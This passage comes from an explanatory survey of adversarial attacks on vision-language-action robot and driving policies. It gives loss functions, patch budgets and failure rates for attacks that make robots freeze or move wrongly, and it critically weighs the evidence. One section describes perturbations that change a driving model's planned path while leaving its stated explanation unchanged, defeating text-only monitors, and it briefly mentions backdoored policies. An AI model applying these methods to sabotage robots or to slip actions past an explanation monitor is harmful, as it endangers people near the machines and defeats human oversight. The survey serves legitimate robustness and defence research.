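Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that freezes the robot should keep working longer than one that causes a wrong movement. If the arm moves, the camera view changes and the perturbation may no longer fit, but a frozen robot keeps seeing nearly the same image. The argument is reasonable for a still scene, and OpenVLA's lack of memory strengthens it, but they never tested it in a running task. A person walking past or a change in the light could also make the perturbation stop working, and computing a new one takes 100 steps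 with gradients for all 20 instructions.

A stopped robot can be harder to notice than one that moves wildly, because it may appear to be on standby or finished. For an industrial arm, stopping may be the safe response to a fault. The danger of stopping depends on what the robot was doing, such as driving in traffic or assisting in surgery.

### Changing the action but not the explanation

Some newer models write a short explanation before they act, and a supervisor or another program can check it for signs of trouble. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, tested whether an altered image can change the action without changing a word of the explanation. They used Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, and InstructVLA, which controls a robot arm.

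Both models compute the text and the action from the same hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the network. Many different hidden states lead to the same sentence, which leaves room for the action to change. Feng and colleagues look for the direction in which a small change to the hidden state moves the action most. They then subtract the part of that direction that would also change the likelihood of the original words. What remains is a direction $d$ that should move the action without affecting the text. The full attack maximises

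$$L = L_{\text{act}} - \lambda_1\big(\Delta L_{\text{NLL}} + \Delta m\big) + \lambda_2 \cos(\Delta h,\ d)$$

The first term is the distance between the attacked and clean actions. The second is a penalty that grows when the original words become less likely ($\Delta L_{\text{NLL}}$) or lose their lead over the next-best words ($\Delta m$). The third rewards a change in the hidden state, $\Delta h$, in the direction of $d$. The attacker has the model's weights and runs 200 optimisation steps per scene. Changes to the whole image stay within 0.05 on the model's normalised pixel scale, or about 6/255 if that scale runs from −1 to 1.

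Alpamayo receives 16 images, from four cameras at four moments, and plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. Feng and colleagues used 200 recorded scenes, 154 of which had marked obstacles. They counted a "silent collision" if the planned path was free of collisions without the attack but hit something with it, and the wording of the explanation stayed exactly the same.

| Attack on Alpamayo | Average shift of the path | Explanation unchanged | Silent collisions |
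|---|---|---|---|
| Action term only | 70.1 m | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| With text penalty | 69.2 m | 83.0% | 48.7% |
| With text penalty and guidance along $d$ | 53.0 m | 89.5% | 52.6% |
| Guided attack, patch on the road ahead | 39.8 m | 70.5% | 35.1% |

An attack that ignored the text nearly always changed it, but a simple penalty prevented most of those changes. The extra guidance made the text more stable, but the difference in silent collisions (81 scenes compared with 75) could be due to chance. The patch in the last row had a budget ten times as large and covered 13% of the image squares. Feng and colleagues optimised it separately for each scene and inserted it digitally, so the result doesn't show whether a printed patch would work.

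The geometric explanation is less certain than the collisions. In Alpamayo, the action direction overlapped the text directions by only 1.87%, but random directions overlapped them by about 1%, since most directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles. Changing the hidden state directly gave better evidence. A change along $d$ moved the path 44 to 48 times as far as a change of the same size along the text directions, although the path still moved only 14 centimetres.

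These are also predictions on recorded scenes. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and can't brake, and the car never gets a new frame to correct its plan. The comparison doesn't include random image noise. Each perturbation took about 14 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, far too long for live traffic. A program that checks the plan itself might also easily catch a path that shifts by an average of 53 metres.

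On InstructVLA, the guided attack left the text unchanged in 85.0% of 200 examples, compared with 77.5% for the attack that used only the text penalty. Even the attack that ignored the text left it unchanged in 72.5%. The model writes one sentence of about ten words for every 16 movement steps, and a sentence saying it will move a cup to the sink fits many different movements. Feng and colleagues measured how much the predicted movement changed, but not whether the arm failed its task.

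Even without an attack, Alpamayo's explanations only partly indicate what the car will do. Feng and colleagues gave a language model only the explanations from 1,181 clean scenes and asked whether the car would stop. It was right in 84.3% of cases, but always answering "no" would have been right in 75.5%. In 36.9% of the scenes, the same explanation also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common explanation, about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanied plans to drive from 10 to 208 metres.

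Such an explanation may describe the situation correctly without determining how the car moves. In some cases the reason given for stopping was a red light, but the car was already standing still and drove off within the 6.4 seconds. A monitor that reads only the text can therefore miss a dangerous plan, and Feng and colleagues conclude that it must check the planned action as well.

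## Patches that target a robot's action output

A printed patch stays the same while the robot works, so the attacker needs one pattern that keeps causing wrong movements as the view changes. One approach optimises the patch directly against the policy's movement commands. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tried three objectives on OpenVLA. Two are meant only to spoil the movement, either by making it as different as possible from the correct one or by sending the gripper in the wrong direction. The third pulls the movement toward a value the attacker has chosen.

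### Three ways to score a wrong movement

Since a shift to the next of OpenVLA's action bins hardly changes the movement, the discrepancy objective scores how far the movement shifts, not just whether the bin changes. For each attacked dimension $i$, the program finds the end of the range that lies farthest from the correct action and minimises

$$L_{\text{discrepancy}} = \sum_i \Big(\sum_b P_i(b)\,y_b - y_i^{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

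where $P_i(b)$ is the probability that the model gives to bin $b$, $y_b$ is the value of that bin on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i^{\text{far}}$ is the far end. The inner sum is the average movement that the model has in mind.

Suppose the correct value is 0.7, so the far end is about 0. If the model puts all its probability on 0.7, the loss is 0.49. Moving all of that probability to 0.69 lowers the loss only to 0.48, but moving 40% of it to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.21. The optimisation therefore favours large changes over a shift to the next bin.

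The direction objective uses only the three dimensions that shift the gripper:

$$L_{\text{direction}} = 0.8\,\cos(a', a) + 0.2\,\frac{1}{\lVert a' - a\rVert}$$

Here $a$ is the correct movement and $a'$ is the movement the model predicts when it sees the patch. If the correct movement is 0.5 along one axis, a predicted movement of the same length has a loss of about 0.28 if it is sideways and −0.6 if it is straight back. A predicted movement of 0.4 in the correct direction has a loss of 2.8, so the optimisation avoids it.

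The targeted objective sums $-\log P$ of the chosen bin over the attacked dimensions. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues chose zero as the target, which means no movement in each attacked dimension.

Their patches cover 5% of the image, and the program rotates and skews them at random during optimisation.

### Failure rates in simulation

Wang and colleagues made one set of patches from LIBERO-Long images and another from BridgeData V2, whose images come from a real robot. They call the second setting "physical", but the failure rates they report for it also come from LIBERO simulation. In both settings, a program pasted the patch into the camera image at a position that hid neither the robot nor the objects. They tested four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned for one LIBERO suite, with 500 runs per suite. These are the average task failure rates for patches that attacked the three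 position dimensions:

| Patch | Made from simulated images | Made from real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Correct bins made less likely | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Largest discrepancy | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Target of zero movement | 100% | 86.6% |

All 2,000 runs with the discrepancy patch failed, which gives the paper its headline failure rate of 100%. Without the patch, 23.5% of runs would have failed anyway, so the patch raised the failure rate by 76.5 percentage points.

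With patches made from simulated images, the new objectives made little difference on this measure, because the simple attack of making the correct bins less likely already made nearly every run fail. With patches made from real images, the discrepancy objective was clearly better. The direction objective did worse than the simple attack in both settings.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the predicted movement was from the correct one, as a share of the largest possible deviation. With patches made from simulated images, this share was 11.4% for the simple attack and 17.9% for the discrepancy attack. Even the stronger patch produced movements far from the extremes it was optimized for, but repeated errors of this size made every run fail.

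The effect of the targeted attack depends on which action dimension it manipulates. Holding forward and backward movement at zero caused 99.5% of runs to fail, compared with 67.6% for rotation around the same axis. Picking up a bowl often doesn't require that rotation.

Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the predicted and target values, because a failure rate doesn't show whether the arm followed the attacker's target. They tried targets other than zero as well. With a target of 1.0, the largest possible movement along the axis, the average distance was only 0.13. But the robot still completed its task in 21.6% of runs, which would hardly be possible if the arm had kept moving at nearly full speed in one direction. The patch probably steered single predictions better than whole runs.

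*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also targets an action the attacker chooses, but uses patches that look like ordinary pictures. It covers both an attacker who has access to the policy's gradients and one who can only submit images and instructions and observe the predicted actions.

### The real-robot trials

Wang and colleagues then put a discrepancy patch in view of a real UR10e arm with one fixed camera. The tasks were putting a carrot or an ear of corn on a plate, putting a carrot into a bowl, and turning a pot upright. They considered only tasks that the robot completed without the patch. With the patch in view, it failed 43% of the time, over 100 trials in total.

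The patch was much less effective on the real robot than in simulation. The 43% is not directly comparable to the 100% from simulation, which includes tasks that OpenVLA fails without an attack, but excluding those tasks would still have left the simulation rate at 100%.

The trials also don't show how much of the 43% came from the optimisation. Wang and colleagues report no real-robot runs with a random patch, and a robot that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. With 100 trials, the standard error is about five percentage points. Still, a patch made from stored images coincided with frequent failures on a real arm, without any adjustment to that arm or its camera.

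Some of the patches look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA relies on the appearance of the robots in its training data, and so misjudges the arm's position when a patch resembles a joint. They didn't test this explanation separately.

### A black-box test on LLaRA

The four versions of OpenVLA share their design and starting weights, so a patch that works on all of them hasn't shown that it works on a different kind of policy. For that, Wang and colleagues pasted their patches into the top-left corner of the images seen by LLaRA, another robot policy, in the VIMA simulator. They used eight patches at each of four difficulty levels:

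| Difficulty | Failure rate without a patch | Range across the eight patches |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10.0% | 12.7% to 16.3% |
| Level 2 | 11.9% | 16.5% to 27.2% |
| Level 3 | 20.8% | 26.2% to 29.2% |
| Level 4 | 66.2% | 67.5% to 76.4% |

Every patch raised LLaRA's failure rate, but usually by less than ten percentage points. The test had no random-noise patch for comparison. On OpenVLA, random noise raised the average failure rate by 4.8 points, so much of the effect on LLaRA could come simply from having an odd object in the corner of the image.

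A patch also has to work on parts of the task that the attacker hasn't seen. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) computes a patch from only the beginning of a run and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The patch is optimized to make the arm's path more curved and to disrupt the model's recognition of the target object. It significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

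### How π0 turns noise into a movement

The attacks on OpenVLA exploit the way it chooses among bins, which many newer policies don't do. Physical Intelligence designed one of these newer policies, π0, to output up to 50 motor commands a second. According to *π0* (2024), a part of the network called the action expert generates a block of future actions together by flow matching.

In training, a program takes a recorded block of actions $A$ and an equally long list of random numbers $\varepsilon$, and mixes them:

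$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The network takes the mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings as input, and learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$. This difference is called the velocity because it describes how fast and in what direction the mixture changes as $\tau$ increases.

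When the robot is working, there is no recorded movement to mix in. The policy starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted velocity $v$ in $K$ small steps:

$$A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{K}\,v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

where $o$ stands for the images, the instruction and the joint readings. π0 uses ten steps, with the same images in each. A patch in the camera image can therefore influence the velocity at every step.

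An error in an early step changes the starting point for all later ones. Suppose a policy with only four steps has to choose one number, and that two movements are equally good: 1 centimetre to the right (+1) or 1 centimetre to the left (−1). At each step it heads for whichever is nearer. The noise happens to start at 0.2, so the correct velocity is 0.8. In the second column below, an error changes only the first velocity, from 0.8 to −1.2:

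| | No error | Error in the first step only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After step 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| After step 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| After step 3 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| After step 4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The gap grows from 0.5 after the first step to 2.0 at the end, even though the last three steps work correctly. If +1 were the only good movement, those same steps would bring the value back through 0.27 and 0.63 to 1.0. An early error can therefore grow or disappear, depending on what the network has learned.

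### Whether π0 resists attacks

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared π0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO tasks under 17 kinds of disturbance, including camera noise, changed lighting, pushes against the arm and reworded instructions. The average success rate was 62.6% for π0 and 34.4% for OpenVLA. π0-FAST, which has the same vision-language model as π0 but outputs actions as tokens, scored about five percentage points lower than π0. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that π0's way of generating actions makes it more robust.

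*DRIFT*, by Hoseong Tae and Jong-Seok Lee, cites this benchmark as reporting that π0 resists simple adversarial perturbations. But the benchmark's disturbances were mostly random or natural, and none was an image optimised to mislead the model. π0's lead may also come partly from being better at the tasks to begin with. It succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed runs, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA in the tests by Wang and colleagues. When a tenth of the pixels were dead, π0 did no better than OpenVLA, succeeding in 20.8% of runs compared with 21.6%.

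Tae and Lee's own comparison provides stronger evidence that π0 resists simple attacks. They adapted the discrepancy attack to π0 by maximising the change in the finished block of actions, but the attack lowered the success rate by only 13.2%. They argue that such attacks fail because they don't account for the steps by which π0 arrives at its actions.

### Attacking the first denoising step

The DRIFT patch targets the velocity at the first step, where the policy still has pure noise. The program gives the policy the same noise twice, once with the clean wrist-camera image and once with the patch in it, and maximises

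$$L = \lVert v(\varepsilon, o_{\text{patched}}) - v(\varepsilon, o_{\text{clean}})\rVert^2$$

averaged over 696 stored camera images. The patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and always sits at the bottom centre, over the gripper. It takes 500 rounds of optimisation on a single consumer graphics card. Because the score needs only the first step, each round avoids running the other nine.

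Tae and Lee optimised each patch on images from LIBERO-Spatial and then used it unchanged in all four suites. They made three patches per method and ran 100 episodes per suite with each. Their measure is the relative drop in the success rate, so a fall from 95% to 19% would count as 80%:

| Patch | Drop on π0 | Drop on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Aimed at the finished actions | 13.2% | 30.5% |
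| Aimed at visual features | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| Aimed at the first denoising step | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The newer π0.5 needed a larger patch, 64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of the image. The patch aimed at visual features was also this size on both models. With the DRIFT patch, π0 completed on average fewer than one of every 400 runs, compared with 380 of every 400 without a patch.

The patches behind the 30.5% on π0.5 differed widely. On LIBERO-Spatial, the three patches aimed at the finished actions had a mean of 34.7% and a standard deviation of 46.2 percentage points. A spread that large would result if one patch had stopped nearly every run and the other two almost none. An attacker who made several patches and kept the best could therefore do much better than the average, even without attacking the denoising steps.

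In five episodes that Tae and Lee examined closely, the attacked robot closed its gripper after about four control steps, whereas without the patch it waited until about step 46, when it had reached the bowl. The attacked robot's arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 centimetres. They also found that, in one task, the share of the model's attention for the word "bowl" that went to the patch's part of the image rose from 1.7% to between 28% and 33%.

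The patch doesn't need extreme colours to work. Tae and Lee limited how far its pixels could change from their starting values. With a limit of 5% of the brightness range, the patch reduced the robot's success rate by at most 8.2%, but with a limit of 10%, it reduced the rate by 97%.

### Why attacking more steps worked less well

Tae and Lee found that a patch optimised against a single step did more damage than one optimised against several early steps together. The drop was 99.8% with the single step, 77.5% with the first three steps and 79.7% with the first five.

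They attribute this to the steps requiring different changes to the patch. The program adds up the gradients from each step, so they can partly cancel. If brightening a pixel raises the error at one step by 3 units but lowers it at another by 2, only 1 of the combined 5 units is left. Across all ten steps of π0, 45% of the combined gradient remained after this cancellation. The gradients of the first and last steps pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35.

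A test of this explanation used PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that works against another gradient. With PCGrad, the drop grew from 92% to 100% with three steps and from 77% to 100% with five, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% with ten.

The gradient conflict is probably real, but it may not explain the whole difference. In the three-step attack, 94% of the combined gradient survived even without PCGrad, and it's unclear why losing the other 6% would weaken the attack by 22 percentage points. The five-step attack had more cancellation than the three-step attack but did slightly better in the main test. The results also varied a lot between patches, with a standard deviation of 27.7 points on LIBERO-Goal for the three-step attack.

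Patches aimed at any one of the first six steps stopped nearly every run, while patches aimed at any one of the last four had almost no effect. Tae and Lee chose the first step partly because attacking it takes the least computation. When they included the patch in π0's input during only one early step, the resulting error first shrank and then grew about threefold, so later steps don't reliably correct it.

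*FlowHijack* (2026) also exploits the early steps, but through a backdoor. The attacker trains the policy to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. According to Tae and Lee, that attack needs a wide range of early steps because it has to train a new behaviour into the network. A DRIFT attacker leaves the network unchanged and only looks for an image that misleads it.

### What a DRIFT attacker needs

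A DRIFT attacker needs π0's weights to prepare the patch, though not while the robot is running. Tae and Lee found that patches transferred poorly between π0 and π0.5, so having the weights of a similar model may not be enough. The attacker also needs physical access to the robot to put the patch on its gripper as a sticker.

Tae and Lee tested the attack only in LIBERO simulation. They describe the patch as a sticker two to three centimetres wide, but a program pasted it into the wrist-camera image at exact pixel coordinates. A fixed position is more realistic for a wrist camera than for one that watches the scene from outside, because the wrist camera moves with the gripper. But a real sticker could shift in the image when the fingers open, and an object in front of it would hide it, whereas the pasted patch stays in place and covers whatever is there.

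### Choosing which object the robot fails to handle

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a simulated patch on the table look more realistic by treating it as part of the scene, so that both cameras see it in perspective and objects can partly hide it. They optimised the patch, a square 25 centimetres wide, to change the action expert's internal values just before the policy turns them into movements. FastWAM, the policy they used to make the patches, succeeded in 95.5% of runs without a patch, 62.3% with a random one and about 34% with an optimised one. The optimised patches also lowered π0's success rate from 93% to about 25%, although π0 was not used to make them.

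These rates apply to a patch underneath an object that the robot has to pick up. When the same kind of patch was elsewhere on the table, FastWAM still succeeded in 73% to 86% of runs.

Liu and colleagues used this to choose which object the robot would fail on. In six tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second one. Across five policies, 2% to 3% of runs succeeded, but in 87% to 90% of the failed runs the robot had handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore pick the object by moving the patch, without optimising it again. This test had no random patch for comparison. In the main test, a random patch under an object had caused many failures, so some of the selectivity may come from having any conspicuous square under the object. Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and report that the printed versions disrupted a real robot.

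## Patches that target a robot's visual features

An attacker who designs a patch to change a robot's movement commands needs gradients from the whole policy, and the resulting patch depends on how that policy represents its actions. The attacker can avoid both problems by scoring the patch only on how it changes the visual features that the language model receives. If those features misrepresent the scene, the robot will probably move incorrectly whatever kind of action head the policy has.

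### How the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack works

Xu and colleagues introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in October 2025. "Embedding" means a feature vector. The attacker needs the weights of the vision encoder, the projector and the part of the model that turns words into vectors, but not those of the rest of the language model or the action head. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of arm the policy controls.

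The optimisation maximises two terms. The first measures how far the image features have moved from the clean ones:

$$L_{\text{distance}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(p_i,\,p'_j)/\tau}}$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of square $i$ in the clean image, $p'_i$ is its vector with the patch in view, $N$ is the number of squares and $\tau$ is a constant. The formula has the same form as CLIP's training loss, except that the attacker wants it to be high. The fraction is large when each clean square resembles its own patched version more than it resembles the other patched squares. As it shrinks, the features become a less reliable guide to what is where. Lowering all the similarities equally would leave the fraction unchanged, so this term mainly rewards mixing up the squares.

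The second term measures how much the patch changes the similarity between the image and the instruction:

$$L_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,\,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,\,w_j)\big|$$

where $w_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th of $M$ instruction tokens. The direction of the change doesn't matter. If a square that shows a bowl has a similarity of 0.3 to the word "bowl", changing it to 0.1 scores as well as changing it to 0.5.

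The first version of the paper swaps the headings of the two formulas, but the symbols make clear which is which. Xu and colleagues scaled the two terms to a similar size, then gave the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. They optimised each patch for up to 50,000 rounds with 16 LIBERO images per round.

The second term may not add much. When Xu and colleagues varied the weights, OpenVLA was vulnerable at every setting, including those that left out one term. π0 failed more often as the weight of the distance term grew. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed EDPA on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model that OpenVLA's developers started from. They argue that the model's image and instruction vectors already match poorly on robot images, so the second term has little to disrupt.

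### EDPA's results on three policies

OpenVLA failed 100% of its runs in all four LIBERO suites when an EDPA patch was in view. Its failure rates ranged from 12.0% to 48.1% with clean images and from 34.8% to 74.9% with a random-noise patch. EDPA ignores the language model, but it caused more failures in this test than the discrepancy and direction patches, which need gradients from the whole model and had an average failure rate of about 97%.

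OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues made a separate patch for each view. These two policies were more robust:

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-OFT, clean | OpenVLA-OFT, random | OpenVLA-OFT, EDPA | π0, clean | π0, random | π0, EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.4% | 8.1% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 29.8% |
| Object | 2.0% | 15.9% | 52.3% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 39.5% |
| Goal | 2.8% | 5.1% | 80.8% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 44.3% |
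| Long | 4.9% | 28.1% | 86.4% | 40.8% | 51.9% | 70.7% |

On average, EDPA raised the failure rate over clean images by 74.7 percentage points for OpenVLA, 62.0 for OpenVLA-OFT, and 31.4 for π0. Compared with the random patch, the increases were about 53, 50, and 27 points, respectively.

The random patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by 21 points in the study by Xu and colleagues, but by only 4.8 points in the study by Wang and colleagues. Placement is a likely reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues put patches where they hid neither the robot nor the objects, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover something important.

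An attacker might not have images of the robot's actual tasks. When Xu and colleagues made the patches from LIBERO-Spatial images alone, OpenVLA still failed every run in the other three suites. In those suites, OpenVLA-OFT failed 55.1% of runs on average, compared with 3.2% on clean images, and π0 failed 48.3%, compared with 18.4%.

Not having the robot's own version of the model is a bigger obstacle. Patches made on the publicly released base models gave these average failure rates on the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO:

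| Policy | Random patch | EDPA patch from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 19.4% | 23.9% |

Xu and colleagues report a 9.3-point increase over clean images for π0, but a random patch produces about half of that increase. OpenVLA failed 53.8% of runs with the patches that Pang and colleagues computed on Prismatic-7B, compared with 51.0% with random noise and 51.9% with a plain grey square.

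A later paper, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026), also found EDPA weak on π0. Patches made from LIBERO-Spatial images raised π0's average failure rate only from 8.0% to 18.5%. The two teams may have used different versions of π0, since without a patch it failed 40.8% of the long-task runs in one study and 15% in the other.

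Xu and colleagues examined how a few instruction tokens in OpenVLA attended to the image. With clean images, these tokens attended to the arm and the relevant objects, and random noise hardly changed this. With an EDPA patch in the top left corner, most of the attention in the first layer moved to the patch, and attention in the last layer shifted similarly.

### Why the patches look like robot arms

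EDPA's patches contain shapes that resemble a robot arm, although neither of its terms involves one. Wang and colleagues found similar shapes in some of their own patches, and suspect they appear because the training data covered too few kinds of robot and too few camera angles.

Xu and colleagues believe the problem is that the vision encoder has overfitted to the appearance of robot arms. Robot datasets are small compared with collections of internet images, and most of their pictures come from an external camera pointed at the robot, so the arm appears in every image and fills much of it. The patches offer some support for this view, because EDPA produces arm-like shapes even though it never uses the action head.

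Xu and colleagues also point out that robustness increased with exposure to wrist-camera images. OpenVLA, which they describe as trained mainly on outside views, was the least robust. OpenVLA-OFT, which received wrist-camera images only during fine-tuning, fell in between, and π0, which had them from pretraining, was the most robust. The patches for π0 also looked least like arms. But the three policies also have different action heads, and π0 has a different language model and training data, so the ranking doesn't establish that the camera views caused the difference in robustness.

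Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *VLA-Hijack*. They argue that a policy must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that an arm-like patch makes it plan from the wrong position. Suppose a bowl is 20 centimetres to the right of the gripper and the patch is 10 centimetres beyond the bowl. A policy that mistakes the patch for its gripper would move 10 centimetres to the left, away from the bowl.

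This is plausible for OpenVLA, which receives no joint readings from the robot and gives each movement as a change from the current position. Fu and colleagues start from weaker evidence. Their attention maps show that the model attends to both the arm and the target object, but not that it locates the arm first or needs to.

### Suppressing the real arm and imitating it

Fu and colleagues' attack, also called VLA-Hijack, tries to weaken the features of the real arm while giving the patch features that resemble an arm. They argue that earlier patches left the model's attention divided between the two. The optimisation minimises

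$$L = \frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i,\,z_i)}{\sum_i W_i} + \lambda\,L_{\text{arm}}$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the clean and attacked vectors of square $i$. The first term is the suppression. The weight $W_i$ comes from the attention map in the encoder's last layer and runs from 1 for the least attended square to 3 for the most attended. Fu and colleagues assume that the highly attended squares show the arm. Since even the least attended square has a weight of 1, this term pushes the features of the whole image away from their clean values, with extra emphasis on the squares that probably show the arm.

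The term $L_{\text{arm}}$ applies only to the squares that the patch covers, and it switches between two versions every five steps. One version pulls their features toward the text vectors of words such as "robot", "claw" and "end-effector". The other pulls them toward the average features of the real arm, which a segmentation model has cut out of a clean image:

$$L_{\text{arm}} = 1-\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega}\cos(z'_j,\,v_{\text{arm}})$$

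Here $\Omega$ is the set of squares under the patch and $v_{\text{arm}}$ is the arm's average vector. Using both versions at once worked less well than alternating between them. On UniVLA, a policy not used to make the patch, the average failure rate was 66.3% with both versions together and 74.3% when they alternated. Fu and colleagues think the two versions require conflicting changes to the pixels.

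### Results on twelve models

The main transfer test used real robot images from BridgeData V2 and the base version of OpenVLA to make a patch covering 5% of the image. Fu and colleagues then pasted it into LIBERO simulations run by 12 other models. These were OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, each in four versions fine-tuned for the four suites, with 500 runs per version. As controls, they used random noise and an ordinary picture of a robot arm. These are the average failure rates:

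| Policy | Clean | Random noise | Arm picture | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 17.8% |
| All 12 models | 13.0% | 16.1% | 23.5% | 63.7% |

The paper's main result, an average of 63.68%, combines near-total failure on OpenVLA with only a small effect on CronusVLA. Results also varied within UniVLA, from 17.8% on the Goal version to 100% on the Object version.

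Fu and colleagues report that their attack beats earlier ones by at least 42.66 percentage points. They compared it with eight variants of Wang and colleagues' patches, which averaged between 18.3% and 21.0%, but not with EDPA, the closest competitor. In their tests, the discrepancy patch made OpenVLA fail only 35.9% of runs, although Wang and colleagues had reported 100% with the same dataset, model and patch size. This unexplained difference makes the size of the advantage uncertain.

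The older attack, the discrepancy patch, did much better when Fu and colleagues made the patches from simulated images on OpenVLA's Spatial version. It then caused at least 92% of runs to fail on every version of OpenVLA, but no more than 24.8% on any version of UniVLA. VLA-Hijack caused between 25.2% and 100% of runs to fail on UniVLA. Across the 11 models not used to make the patches, the average failure rate was 37.5% with the discrepancy patch and 61.6% with VLA-Hijack. Most of VLA-Hijack's advantage in this test therefore came from UniVLA.

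Patches made on the four versions of UniVLA also worked on the remaining 11 models, causing average failure rates of 53.0% to 64.4%. Fu and colleagues didn't test their attack on a physical robot, and neither did Xu and colleagues with EDPA.

### What the controls support

The arm picture is useful evidence because nobody optimised it. On OpenVLA, the failure rate was 18 percentage points higher with the picture than with random noise, which suggests that the appearance of an arm can mislead the policy. The difference was much larger in the Spatial suite (66.2% with the picture and 26.8% with noise) than in the Goal suite (28.8% and 24.6%). The picture had little effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA. Fu and colleagues didn't test a picture of another object, so part of the effect on OpenVLA could come from having any realistic object in view.

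VLA-Hijack's results also depend on more than the patch's resemblance to an arm. When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression term, the failure rate on UniVLA fell almost to its level without an attack. Removing the text version or the image version of the imitation term also weakened the patch, but less. The suppression term affects the whole image, so it may work by damaging the features generally rather than by suppressing the arm in particular. Comparing the attention weights with equal weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's main experiments don't include that comparison.

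Wang, Xu and Li measured the effect on the arm's features directly. They used clean images to learn how the features of arm squares and background squares typically vary, then scored each square by which group it fitted better. A discrepancy patch on OpenVLA produced strongly arm-like features at its own location and left the features of most of the image unchanged. VLA-Hijack weakened the arm-like features where the real arm was, but also changed features across much of the image. Wang, Xu and Li suggest that it may be hard to suppress the arm's features without disturbing those of the rest of the image.

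They also placed a second, natural-looking robot arm in the camera view. The average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites were:

| Change to the image | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 8.0% |
| EDPA patch | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 98.0% | 78.8% |
| Second robot arm | 96.0% | 54.8% |

The second arm harmed OpenVLA nearly as much as the optimised patches did, and it harmed π0 more than EDPA did. This is the best evidence that the policies confuse another arm with their own. It is especially striking for π0, which receives joint readings that give its arm's position independently of the camera. But a second arm is also a large, unfamiliar obstacle, and the results don't include a test with an equally large object of another kind.

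In another experiment, Wang, Xu and Li optimised a discrepancy patch on OpenVLA with a penalty for changing the features of the squares that show the arm. The patch still worked well with a small penalty. As the penalty grew, the arm's features stayed closer to their clean values and the attack weakened until it did about as much harm as random noise. This supports the idea that the attack works partly by disturbing the arm's features. However, a large penalty on any part of the image could weaken a patch, because the optimisation then gives less weight to changing the movement. Repeating the experiment with the penalty on the squares showing the target object, or on an equal number of background squares, would show whether the arm's features matter more to the attack than others.

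The controls support the view that disturbing how a policy sees its arm is one effective way to make it fail, particularly on OpenVLA. They don't establish that the policy has to find its arm before anything else, or whether the weakness lies in the encoder, as Xu and colleagues believe, or in how the rest of the policy uses the encoder's features. There are probably other ways to make a policy fail. The patches that Liu and colleagues put under objects target the action expert's internal values, and their objective has no term for the arm. On LaWAM, a policy not used to make the patches, one of them cut the success rate from 99.0% to 41.8%, while a random patch cut it only to 92.3%.

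Fu and colleagues attribute VLA-Hijack's success on other policies to a shared need to find their own arm. Another possible explanation is that some of the policies have closely related encoders. Pang and colleagues point out that OpenVLA and UniVLA both come from Prismatic-7B, which combines SigLIP and DINOv2, so a patch made on one might work on the other for that reason alone. Neither the weak results on CronusVLA nor the high failure rate on π0 settles the question. CronusVLA also differs in using several frames to choose its movements, and Wang, Xu and Li optimised separate patches for π0 instead of reusing the ones from OpenVLA.

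## Shared vision encoders as a common point of failure

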